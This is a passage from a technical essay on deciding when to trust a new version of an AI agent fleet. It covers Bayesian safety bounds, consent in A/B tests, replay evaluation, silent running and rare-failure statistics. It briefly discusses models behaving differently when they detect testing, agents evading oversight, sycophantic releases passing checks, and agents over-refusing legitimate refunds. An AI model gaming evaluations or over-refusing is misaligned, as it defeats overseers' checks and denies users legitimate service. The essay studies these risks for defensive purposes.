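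They also plan a test fleet for public roads. A decision-maker is 80% confident that the vehicle causes no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and requires 90% confidence that the test will cause none. These figures give $k = 3$. One vehicle runs in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. After three months without an accident, the fleet has completed 13 vehicle-months and has a horizon of 39, which nine vehicles would use up in 4.3 months. The formula treats the accident rate as zero when the vehicle meets its target. At 10,000 kilometres per vehicle per month, this is a fair approximation for about the first 100 vehicle-months, in which a vehicle that only just meets the target would have about a 1% chance of an accident.

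An operator of agents has more reason to keep track of the horizon than a car maker does, because agents don't have to be manufactured before the fleet can grow. Expanding B from 100 agents to 10,000 takes minutes and shortens the horizon a hundredfold.

### How much rests on the prior

Bishop and colleagues calculate the $P$ that an operator needs for a given extension.

| Further operation, as a multiple of the clean record | $P$ needed for 90% confidence | $P$ needed for 95% confidence | $P$ needed for 99% confidence |
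|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The safety record provides substantial support for modest extensions. An operator who starts with even odds that the system is fault-free can still be 95% confident that it will run without failure for another fifth of the operation it has already completed. For long extensions, confidence depends almost entirely on the operator's prior belief that the system is fault-free.

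The forecast can never fall below $P$, since a system with no fault stays clean forever. An operator who wants 95% confidence and starts with a $P$ of 0.95 therefore needs no record at all. With a $P$ of 0.82, the same operator can extend the record to at most twice its current length. Two engineers could easily hold these different views of the same deletion check, and they could not tell from the record which of them was right.

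The same property does limit the total risk. Under the harm budget, each stage of the release added its own chance of exceeding the budget. Here every stage carries the risk of the same possible fault, so with a $P$ of 0.92 the chance that B ever deletes a database is at most 8%, however many stages there are.

The method cannot justify the first step, though. With no tasks on record, the horizon is zero, and a $P$ of 0.92 alone falls short of 95%, so someone has to accept the first 10,000 tasks on other grounds. The operator also has to keep using the original $P$ with the whole record, because raising $P$ after each clean stage and then applying the formula to the full record would count the same evidence twice.

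Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest basing $P$ initially on the fraction of similar systems that turned out to have no safety faults after passing similar checks. Nuclear protection systems may have such a history, but agents built on language models mostly don't, and the models are far too complex for anyone to claim that they are free of faults. Bishop and colleagues say much the same of self-driving software, though they think a substantial $P$ is plausible for simple safety monitors in controlled settings, such as one that brakes when an obstacle comes too close. The deletion check is the nearest equivalent in the fleet, and the operator's 92% would have to come from testing that code rather than from confidence in the model behind it.

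Even careful engineers overrate their systems. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. In a later position paper, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much such errors matter. Suppose a safety case claims that the chance of an accident per use is at most $q_L$, the claim has probability $p_L$ of being right, and the chance is at most $q_H$ if it is wrong. The expected chance of an accident on the next use is then at most

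$$p_L\,q_L + (1-p_L)\,q_H.$$

If the claim is one in a billion, confidence in it is 99%, and the worst case is one in a thousand, the bound is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times worse than the claim. Almost all of the bound comes from the 1% doubt, so tightening the claim to one in a trillion would barely change it.

Clean operation lowers this bound slowly. An assessor with 80% confidence in a claim of one in 100,000 needs 1,000 clean uses to bring the bound down to even one in 10,000. A fleet of agents completes 1,000 tasks in under a minute and a half, so volume is less of an obstacle than it is for aircraft, but it is harder to know whether those tasks resemble next month's.

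An operator who can't claim that a system is free of faults can still claim a low failure rate, as in the road test. But the worst-case calculation then never treats the system as better than the claimed rate. If the claim is one mishap in 1,000 tasks, even a billion clean tasks will not bring the calculated rate below that. The operator needs other evidence, such as simulation or proofs about parts of the code, to support a stronger claim.

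### Carrying A's record over to B

All this concerns a single, unchanging version, but operators of agents change versions often. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Under that rule, if an operator edited one line of B's prompt, B's earlier record would no longer count. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, find this too strict. Small changes can make a system drastically less reliable, but they rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though less than it was before the change.

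They express the relevance as a probability $\phi$ that B is no worse than A, and ask what could support it. B may have come from a better development process, although a good process sometimes produces a poor system. B may be A with known defects fixed, in which case $\phi$ should reflect how often such fixes have made similar systems worse. The support is strongest when B is A with an added independent monitor that can only stop unsafe actions, since B can then fail unsafely only where A would have too. Even this leaves a little doubt, because added safety equipment has occasionally made systems less safe.

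Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate the effect of $\phi$ for an autonomous vehicle. The goal is 95% confidence that the vehicle's rate of fatalities per mile is no higher than that of American drivers in 2013. If the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that version A is a hundred times safer than those drivers, A needs 69 million miles without a fatality, compared with 275 million in a standard test that ignores prior knowledge. If the assessor were only 10% confident, A would need 476 million. In the 90% case, the manufacturer replaces A with B after A has driven its 69 million miles.

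| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Fatality-free miles B still has to drive |
|---|---|
| Certain | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt adds more than a quarter of the original test distance to what B must drive. With 80% confidence, B has to drive more than twice as far as A did, even though A's record ought to help. This is because the assessor had direct grounds for thinking A very safe but has only the comparison with A as evidence for B's safety. If the same direct grounds apply to B, the assessor should state them as well. Salako and colleagues find that this noticeably raises confidence in B.

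A longer clean record for A can even lower confidence in B. Under the 99% assumption, a billion clean miles for A would give almost 99% confidence in B before B had driven at all, but 20 billion would give only about 91%. This happens because the worst-case prior includes a scenario in which A is almost perfect and B falls just short of the requirement, and the longer A's clean record, the better it fits that scenario. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience doesn't support such a belief, and they agree. But they argue that nothing the assessor has stated rules it out, so the assessor should look for evidence that does. That seems like a good discipline, but it also makes the number of miles depend partly on how thoroughly the assessor has written down their beliefs.

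For agents, a high $\phi$ is hard to defend. The changes that degraded Claude Code in 2026 included a bug in a feature for clearing old reasoning and an instruction to keep answers short, and Anthropic's first checks found neither problem. An operator could estimate $\phi$ from past releases. If 3 of the last 50 made things worse, $\phi$ is about 94%. But that estimate counts only the declines somebody noticed, and prompt edits and new models should hardly be counted together.

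### After the first mishap

If $P$ is the probability that the system cannot cause a mishap, a single mishap reduces it to zero, and the safety argument based on it no longer holds. Bishop and colleagues defend this for early operation. They argue that if a vehicle should have fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres but has one in its first 100,000, losing all confidence is reasonable.

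Later on, a mishap could mean bad luck or a bad system, and they say they cannot yet tell which with their method. Suppose the acceptable rate is one mishap in a million tasks and B exactly meets it. B then has about a 10% chance of a mishap in its first 100,000 tasks and a 50% chance by 700,000.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to records that contain failures. If the vehicle with 69 million clean miles then had a single fatality, their formula would require about 1.5 billion more clean miles to support the same claim again. This is because the worst-case prior allows a safe vehicle to be almost perfect, with one fatality in a million billion miles. A fatality would be so improbable for such a vehicle that it is strong evidence that the vehicle is unsafe.

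The amount of evidence needed also depends on what the log records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers a monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a hazard. Until a failure occurs, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes the two. If the monitor makes one error after about 900 billion correct decisions and the log records the type of error, the monitor needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the calculated number is about a thousandth as large.

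The shorter requirement is a mistake, even though both calculations take the worst case. A good monitor might almost never make one of the two types of error, so a single error of that type is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. The calculation without types doesn't account for this. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never makes that error, no amount of further success restores confidence. An operator whose log doesn't record error types can still be careful by calculating the result for every possible split of the failures between the two types and using the lowest, but recording the type is easier. For agents, the log might distinguish a wrong deletion from a refusal to make a necessary one.

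### What a control group would add

The forecast assumes that future tasks come from the same mix as past ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict the winter, and point out that a single test vehicle can't sample every region where the fleet will operate. Choosing B's first 100 agents at random helps even without a comparison, because their tasks then resemble those of the whole fleet that week, but it doesn't correct for changes in the tasks from one week to the next. Long clean runs can also mislead if easy tasks come in stretches, because the results are then correlated.

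A clean record also doesn't show that B is better than A. Suppose A deletes a database once in 10 million tasks and B once in 2 million. The chance of getting through 60,000 tasks without a deletion is 99.4% for A and 97% for B, so B would almost certainly have a clean record too, even though it deletes databases five times as often.

Running A alongside B would not fix this directly, since neither group is likely to have a deletion to count, but it would help with more common events. Suppose the check normally blocks 40 attempted deletions per million tasks, and B's agents attempt them at only a quarter of that rate. B may be more careful, or customers may have asked for fewer risky operations that week, and B's record alone isn't enough to tell which. If A's agents show the same drop, the week was easy, and B's clean record is weaker evidence of safety than its length suggests.

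A control group can also test the belief that B is no worse than A. In the running example, B's threefold rate of ordinary failures would set off an alarm after about 2.4 days on 1% of the fleet. Wrong refunds don't prove anything about deletions, but an operator who had been 99% sure that B was no worse than A should be much less sure afterwards, and should count less of A's record in B's favour. If a deletion happens, the operator can check whether A's agents were exposed to the same trigger at the time, such as a faulty update to the database software. One deletion isn't enough for a statistical conclusion, but it may help the engineers find the cause.

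The control group adds little if A is unacceptable, or if the only question is whether B can run for another month. Keeping a control group has almost no drawback at the start, when most of the fleet runs A anyway. Later, keeping half the fleet on A halves the rate at which B's safety record grows, and if A is the more dangerous version, it also prolongs A's harm.

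## The case for deciding before users are exposed

A clean safety record can justify running B for longer, but it can't justify the first 10,000 tasks. Lonkar would settle most of the question before those tasks begin, using offline tests, because a live trial puts people at risk who may not have agreed to it, and because an operator can learn a good deal about B without one, from old records, simulation, and running B silently alongside A.

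### Testing people who haven't been asked

In March 2026 a developer found an experiment in Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it writes any code. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users*, the test ran on GrowthBook and had four variants, named null, trim, cut and cap, which gave users progressively barer plans. Cap, the strictest, limited plans to 40 lines, banned sections on context and background, and removed prose paragraphs. Some users were paying $200 a month, and Anthropic had not told them about the test. On March 13, ramoz (2026) objected in *Anthropic, Do Not A/B Test My Workflow* to hidden tests on tools that professionals depend on, and asked for more openness and a way to opt out.

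A shorter plan does no direct harm, such as deleting a database. But users read the plan to check what the agent is about to do, so a plan with less detail could let more mistakes through, and users who don't know the plan has changed can't compensate by checking more carefully. The shorter plan might instead be safer, if people read 40 lines but only skim 200. An operator would struggle to find out which is true without giving both kinds of plan to real users.

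The operator can ask for consent without spoiling the comparison. As in a blinded medical trial, it can tell users that a test is running and let them decline, but not reveal which variant they have. The drawback is that the result then applies only to people who accept.

An operator can also choose whom to expose. In April 2026 Anthropic removed Claude Code from the $20 plan on its pricing page, leaving it only on plans costing $100 or more. The company's head of growth said this was a small test on about 2% of new sign-ups, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Limiting a test to newcomers spares customers who have built their work around the product, but it measures only how newcomers react. In this case everyone could see the change on the public page, and Anthropic changed course within hours.

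For a fleet of agents, the operator might start with its own staff, volunteers, or accounts where a mistake would do little harm. Starting with the customers least likely to complain is tempting but worse, because it reduces the number of failures reported without reducing the number that occur. Some of the people at risk have no choice about taking part. For example, an agent may send a wrong invoice to a customer's supplier, and a test car passes cyclists who don't know about the test.

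### What European law requires of a live test

For some systems, consent is a legal requirement. The European Union's AI Act allows companies to test high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring, in real conditions before putting them on the market, under a plan that they submit to the authorities. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended this permission to AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. It also lets member states allow tests of AI in products such as vehicles and aircraft under national frameworks, but they must notify the European Commission of these frameworks before using them. The extended provisions began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

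The amendment left the rule on consent, Article 61, unchanged. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* reproduces the text, which requires freely given consent before a person takes part. The company must first explain the purpose and conditions of the test, how long the person will be in it, and any inconvenience it may cause. People may refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason or suffering for it. The company must also tell them how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, makes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would prevent the test.

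Most of what a fleet of agents does probably falls outside these rules, since a task like sending refunds is not a high-risk use. The Act's testing rules are also meant for systems that are not yet on the market, so they don't obviously cover a new prompt for a system already in service. But the rules are a useful guide to how taking consent seriously would change a comparison.

The main difficulty is that, under the same recital, companies should delete a participant's personal data when that person withdraws, and people are most likely to withdraw after something has gone wrong. If half of the users who suffer a harmful failure in each group withdraw and their records are deleted, B still appears to fail three times as often as A, but the test takes twice as long to collect enough failures. If B's failures drive away more people than A's do, B looks safer than it is. Losing the records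 of two thirds of B's failures and none of A's would make the two versions look equally safe. An operator could avoid both problems by keeping an anonymous count of failures in each group, if the law allows it.

Reversal is also difficult because an operator can undo a wrong refund but not always a deletion. To honour the right to reversal, the operator would have to limit B to reversible actions. This would protect the participants, but the test would then provide no evidence about the irreversible actions B could take after release.

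### An untested release is also an experiment

Defenders of live tests reply that releasing B to everyone is also an experiment, but without a control group, and that nobody has consented to the extra failures it causes either.

Many people disagree. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) asked 5,873 people in 16 studies about cases ranging from health care to the design of autonomous vehicles. Respondents often rated a test of A against B as inappropriate even when they thought it appropriate to impose either one on everybody untested, and even when there was no reason to prefer A or B. This was partly because people believed that imposing a policy on half of a population requires consent but imposing it on the whole population does not, and partly because they believed that experts should already know what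 works. In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis (2023) dispute how widely the effect holds.

The reply is good when a company would otherwise release B untested. It doesn't answer Lonkar's position, which is that nobody should run an unchecked B on 1% of users or on 100%. The objectors also have a point. A company usually announces a release, so customers can complain or leave. In an unannounced split, customers who pay the same price get different products without knowing it.

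Car makers have a stricter version of Lonkar's position. Liu, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *An architecture for enabling A/B experiments in automotive embedded software*, hold that no version in a split may interfere with road safety or legal compliance. They describe a system in which every car carries A's settings on board, and a server sends B's settings only to cars whose identification numbers it recognises as eligible. The server can change only settings that already exist in the car's software, and the car returns to A's settings when the test ends or in a critical situation. One manufacturer tried this for 18 months on an energy-management function in 50 company cars. Drivers could disconnect from the server by hand, and the experimenters tracked how often they did so as a measure of dissatisfaction.

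Under this approach, the operator uses the split to decide which of two acceptable versions is better, not whether a version is safe. Liu and colleagues admit that guaranteeing the safety requirements while continually releasing new versions seemed impossible when they wrote. Such a guarantee is even harder for agents, because nobody can show in advance that either A or B will send no wrong refunds. The operator can still put the same safeguard in front of both versions, such as the deletion check from the previous section, and not vary it during the experiment. The remaining failures are the ones the operator wants to compare.

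### What old records can settle

The other reason to decide early is that the operator already has A's logs. With replay, the operator runs a proposed version on the recorded inputs to see where that version would have acted differently from A.

Suppose that in a logged task, A looked up an order, read the refund policy, sent the refund and emailed the customer. The operator gives B the same inputs in the same order. B also looks up the order and reads the policy, but then it would ask the customer for a photograph of the damaged goods. The log describes B only up to that point, because the customer never received the request. The next input in the log is a response to a refund that B would not have sent.

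Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out what an operator can conclude from this. If A and B act identically throughout a task, the recorded outcome holds for B too. If B would have ended the task early, any harm before that point still counts, and the operator has to decide what an unfinished task costs. If B would have carried on in a different way, the outcome is open. B's harm rate is therefore

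$$q = q_0 + m\,p,$$

where $q_0$ is the share of tasks that the log already shows would end in harm under B, $m$ is the share left open, and $p$ is the unknown harm rate among the open tasks. Since $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1, the log alone puts $q$ between $q_0$ and $q_0 + m$.

Suppose B is A with one new rule, which changes what the agents do in 1% of tasks. In a day's log of 1,000,000 tasks, 10,000 are open, meaning their outcomes under B are unknown, and the other 990,000 contain 99 of A's 100 failures. The operator can conclude only that B would have had between 99 and 10,099 failures, a range too wide to be useful when failures are this rare.

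But the operator now knows which tasks to check. If B fails three times as often as A overall, 201 of its 300 failures are among those 10,000 open tasks, a rate of about 1 in 50. The operator can rerun open tasks on a copy of the system, where mistakes harm nobody. At that rate, the first failure would appear after about 50 reruns on average. If B were no worse than A on these tasks, the chance of any failure in 50 reruns would be about 0.5%. A live test with B on 10% of the fleet would take six and a half hours to reach a similar conclusion and would cause about five extra failures.

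Replay depends on what the operator logged. Suppose the new rule would have stopped a task at its fifth step, but the log records only that the agent sent a wrong refund at some point. The rule would have prevented a refund sent at the seventh step but not one sent at the third. Zhao, Xu and colleagues measured the effect of this missing detail using 300 logged runs of a coding agent. When the log recorded harm at each step, they could certify that a stopping rule would keep harm below 6.4% of runs. Without that detail, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%. More logs that didn't record harm at each step would not have resolved the ambiguity.

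### What reruns added to a log of 7,200 episodes

Their largest experiment used a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated test computer. Harm meant carrying out an action that broke the sandbox's policy. They logged 7,200 episodes, each a single run of the agent on a task, with no restrictions in force. They considered two rules that would block some of the agent's actions and let it try something else. The lenient rule would block actions in 14% of episodes and the strict one in 41%. They would approve a rule if, with 95% confidence on each measure, harm occurred in at most 25% of episodes and the agent succeeded in at least 37%.

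| Share of episodes with harm | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Possible range, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Estimate after reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Result with the rule in force | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | reject | approve |

Both ranges in the top row include 25%, so the log was not enough to decide either case. A longer log would not have helped much. The agent had never encountered a refusal, so no log could contain its response to one.

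Zhao, Xu and colleagues had saved the state of the sandbox at the points where a rule might intervene. They restored those states and ran only the missing part of each open episode. The estimates imply that about a third of the open episodes ended in harm under the lenient rule and about a sixth under the strict one. The researchers fixed their predictions before seeing any results from runs with the rules in force. Both predictions were within a percentage point of the actual results and led to the right decision.

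Two shortcuts did worse. Treating every refusal as the end of the episode gave a harm rate of 24.45% for the lenient rule, which would have been approved if that figure had been taken at face value. Assuming that the rules made no difference gave a harm rate of 34.45% for both.

The reruns took 15% as many calls to the model as testing both rules in full, and about half as many as a test just large enough to reach both decisions 90% of the time. The size of that smaller test was worked out only afterwards, and neither figure includes the computation used to produce the log. An operator with a running fleet gets a log anyway, though probably without saved states. The comparison also understates what an operator could gain, because every run in the study took place in a sandbox or a simulation. In a real fleet, reruns would reduce harm to users as well as computation.

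The reliability of reruns depends on how closely a restored run resembles a live one. If the harm rate in reruns can be wrong by up to $\gamma$, the estimate of B's overall harm rate can be wrong by up to $m\gamma$. When that error is as large as the gap between B's true rate and the limit, no number of reruns can reliably show that B is acceptable. For the strict rule, $m$ is about 0.35 and the gap is about 9 percentage points, so this happens once $\gamma$ reaches about 0.26. Smaller errors increase the number of reruns needed. For a 5% risk of wrongly approving the strict rule and a 90% chance of rightly approving it, the paper's formula gives a minimum of about 15 reruns on average if restoration is perfect, and about 35 if the error can be as large as 0.1. A live test would need at least 95 full episodes.

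In all four settings where reruns were compared with live results, the reruns underestimated live harm by less than one percentage point. These errors are small, but underestimates are the kind an operator should worry about.

### Where the predictions failed

When the change was a new model, replay could not determine any of the outcomes. Given the recorded inputs, the old model reproduced all 99 episodes, as expected, but the new one reproduced none. With the same result in the running example, B could fail anywhere from 0 to 1,000,000 times a day.

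This is a serious limitation, because many candidate versions are new models. It probably applies to prompt edits too, since the model reads the prompt before its first action. In either case, the operator would have to run whole tasks in simulation. Finding that B is three times worse than A would take roughly 24,000 of them, about as many as B would do in a live test on 1% of the fleet. The simulated tasks would harm nobody, but each would need a realistic copy of some customer's orders, files and correspondence.

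Another prediction failed because the test started the agent in the wrong workspace. In a relay, one agent worked for a while and a second took over its workspace. When Zhao, Xu and colleagues tested the second agent in a clean workspace, it caused harm in 17.8% of runs, compared with 11.5% in the actual relay. When they started it from the saved workspace instead, the rate was just under 12%. The clean start made this agent look more harmful than it was, but the error could also go the other way, since an agent that does well on an empty test account may do badly on one with six years of untidy records.

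Replay also assumes that the agent doesn't know about the change in advance. When a rule was announced in the agent's prompt, the agent gave up in 181 of 400 runs, more than expected from the logs of unannounced runs. A support agent that reads "refunds are now reviewed" might likewise start refusing refunds it would previously have sent, including legitimate ones, before any reviewer steps in.

### Running B without letting it act

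An operator who doesn't trust old logs can use silent parallel running, in which A and B receive the same live inputs, A's actions go ahead, and the operator only records what B would have done. B can process all 1,000,000 tasks a day this way without causing any harmful failures.

B's failures are hard to recognise. Suppose B proposes something different from A in 3% of tasks, or 30,000 a day. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, but reviewing a random sample of 1,000 would take about 33. If all of A's and B's failures are among these disagreements, the sample would contain about 3 of A's and 10 of B's. That would suggest B is worse without putting anyone at risk, but it counts only the failures that a reviewer can see in a proposed action.

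An operator can judge a one-step task, such as sorting an email into a folder, almost completely in this way. Longer tasks have the same problem as replay. The request for a photograph never goes out, so nobody learns whether the customer would have sent one, sent a fake, or cancelled the account. The operator can return B to A's path after each disagreement and ask what it would do next, but then B never faces the results of its own mistakes. The operator can instead simulate the customer's reply, but then the result depends on how accurate the simulation is.

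Silent running also can't measure how people respond to B, since they only ever see A. Reviewers might have noticed the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 release of GPT-4o from single answers, but not its effect on someone after weeks of conversation. Likewise, a reviewer can count the lines in one of Claude Code's shorter plans that no user has seen, but can't tell whether a user would have caught a mistake in it.

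Consent is still an issue, because B reads customers' messages and files, and some customers might object to that even if B never acts on what it reads. The operator also has to make sure that B can't act, even by reading something. For example, searching a database is harmless, but opening a one-time link uses it up.

### How far to trust a pass

Bad versions have passed offline checks before, including the sycophantic GPT-4o and the changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026. The sycophantic GPT-4o also passed a live split, so moving the test to real users would not have been enough to solve the problem. Live tasks do have the advantage of including situations nobody thought to put in a test.

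More troublingly, a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Zhao, Xu and colleagues cite work by Needham and colleagues (2025) and conclude that test results carry over only to deployments with the same signs of testing. Adding more test cases doesn't help if they all look like tests. A random split on live traffic largely avoids the problem, because neither version needs to receive these signs. Silent running only partly avoids it, because although B gets real tasks, a capable model might notice that its emails never get an answer.

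*AGENT-RISK* tested only agents that were not trying to evade oversight, so its results do not cover an agent that tries to look safe. The agents were all built on one family of openly available models and ran in a coding sandbox and a simulated airline booking service. The check that a restored run matched the original covered only the files. A customer's mood, a half-finished bank transfer and the other agents working on the same account are much harder to save and restore.

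An operator can estimate how informative a pass is by comparing earlier offline verdicts with what happened after release. Suppose 10 of every 100 candidates are as bad as B, and the offline tests catch 8 of those 10 while wrongly rejecting 9 of the 90 good ones. Then 83 candidates pass, of which 2 are bad. The share of bad versions among those reaching users falls from 10% to 2.4%, but 9 good versions are delayed or lost. Without further testing, each of the 2 bad versions would still cause 200 extra failures a day across the whole fleet, so Lonkar still runs a small canary for candidates that have passed.

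## What rare failures do to each method

All the methods so far learn by counting failures, which have been common in the running example. Suppose instead that the operator cares about one type of very serious failure, the permanent deletion of a customer's database, and that A causes it once in 100 million tasks. With the whole fleet on A, this would happen once every 100 days on average. B still fails three times as often, so with the whole fleet on B it would happen about once every 33 days.

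### The rule of three

If each task fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean record, the operator can ask how high $p$ could be before such a record would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The answer comes from setting that chance to 0.05 and taking logarithms:

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

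$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in $n$ trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$.

The operator therefore needs 300 million clean tasks to show that B fails no more than once in 100 million. That takes 300 days with B on the whole fleet, or about 82 years with B on 1% of it. After one clean day on 1% of the fleet, the upper bound on B's failure rate is 1 in 3,333, which is 30,000 times A's rate.

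A good version can easily fail this test. If B were exactly as safe as A, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 300 million tasks without a deletion. For an 80% chance, it would have to be about 13 times safer than A. A single deletion raises the requirement to about 474 million tasks.

A clean record also does not justify much further operation by itself. After $n$ tasks without a failure, the true failure rate could still be $3/n$, and at that rate we would expect three failures in the next $n$ tasks. The conservative Bayesian bound described earlier allows longer further operation, but only if the operator starts with strong confidence in the system.

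### Comparing two versions, and the one-event limit

The sequential test still needs about 23 failures to detect a threefold difference at an even split. The fleet now has one failure every 50 days at that split, so the test takes 1,150 days, or a little over three years. With B on 1% of the fleet, it takes about 64 years. Offline simulation would spare customers the failures, but the operator would have to simulate 1.15 billion tasks.

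At an even split, B still causes about 11.5 extra failures before the alarm, however rare failures are. An operator might accept 11.5 extra wrong refunds in order to compare two versions, but is unlikely to accept 11.5 extra deleted databases.

Suppose, then, that even one extra deletion is over the harm budget, and that the operator accepts at most a 5% chance of it. If B is three times as bad as A, this allows about 2.6 million tasks under B, in which B has about a 7% chance of deleting anything. In the other 93% of cases B's record is clean. A clean record is slightly more likely when B is as safe as A, so any rule that raises an alarm on clean records will do so at least as often for a safe B as for a bad one. If $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, this gives

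$$P(\text{alarm} \mid B \text{ bad}) \le P(B \text{ fails at least once} \mid B \text{ bad}) + \alpha .$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, the operator catches the bad B at most about 12% of the time, however the fleet is split and whenever the readings are taken. Running more tasks under A uses none of the budget, but it only improves the estimate of A's rate. When the budget is less than one event, no design that counts those events can compare the versions.

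The budget rule of Li and colleagues can keep harm low in this situation, but the tasks provide almost no evidence about B's safety. An operator who starts with even odds that B is three times as bad would still put the chance at about 49% after 2.6 million tasks without a failure. Any later increase in B's share would be based on the prior.

Counting can still expose a disastrous version. If B deleted a database once in 10,000 tasks, it would probably delete one on its first day running on 1% of the fleet, while A would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing the same. One deletion would be enough to withdraw B, but a customer would already have lost the database.

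### What driverless cars have shown so far

Road deaths are the standard example of this problem. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. At that rate, by the rule of three, a vehicle must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as the average driver, according to a widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In the earlier example from Zhao, Salako and colleagues, strong prior confidence cut this to 69 million miles. If the vehicle's death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers but not zero, RAND estimates that showing the improvement would take about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths expected over that distance.

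Fleets are now approaching the smaller of these distances. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for where its cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages. The intervals assume that each count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, and that the human rate is known.

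| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

All three outcomes are now frequent enough to compare with human driving. Waymo has had only about three crashes in the most serious category, but the comparison is possible because human drivers would have had 58. Deaths are still too rare, and Waymo says it doesn't yet have the mileage to test them separately. At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths.

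Narrower categories contain fewer crashes, so their rates are harder to compare. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer such crashes with an airbag deployment (interval 76% to 98%). But even at 271.3 million miles, Waymo's 19 secondary crashes with an airbag deployment are not significantly fewer than the 30 expected.

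These intervals account only for chance. Nobody assigned trips to Waymo or to human drivers at random, and Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, well outside the interval in the table.

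An independent study also found fewer crashes, but a smaller reduction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers according to Smart Cities Dive, a reduction of 68%. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could plausibly be between about 60% and 76%. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported, and the results varied widely by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

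The institute could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. It can cover every company that files crash reports, but it can't show whether any company's vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers do.

Waymo pools the mileage from all its software releases, so its results don't compare one version with another. It explains that smaller portions of the mileage would have less statistical power, and it relies on a separate safety process to approve each release. If two equally safe releases had each driven half the miles, all three of the most serious crashes would still fall to the same release a quarter of the time. With the same split, the 183 injury crashes would be enough to detect a 50% difference between the releases,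 which takes about 149 crashes on average, but detecting a 10% difference would take thousands.

### Counting near misses

The operator can instead count a precursor, a more common event that tends to come before the serious one. Attempted deletions are an obvious candidate, since the fleet's deletion check blocks them every day. The rate of actual deletions is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt gets past the check. Counting attempts ranks the versions correctly if that chance is the same for both.

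In the earlier example, A attempted 40 deletions per million tasks and B attempted 10. Suppose B's attempts are also harder to recognise, perhaps because it tends to delete files by running a script instead of giving a direct command.

| Version | Attempts per million tasks | Chance that an attempt gets through | Deletions per 100 million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 12 in 4,000 | 3 |

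B makes a quarter as many attempts as A but deletes databases three times as often. After two days at an even split, A would have about 40 attempts and B about 10. If the versions made attempts equally often, the chance of a result this favourable to B would be about 1 in 80,000. The operator would be confident within days that B is safer, and would need about three years of data on deletions to discover that it isn't.

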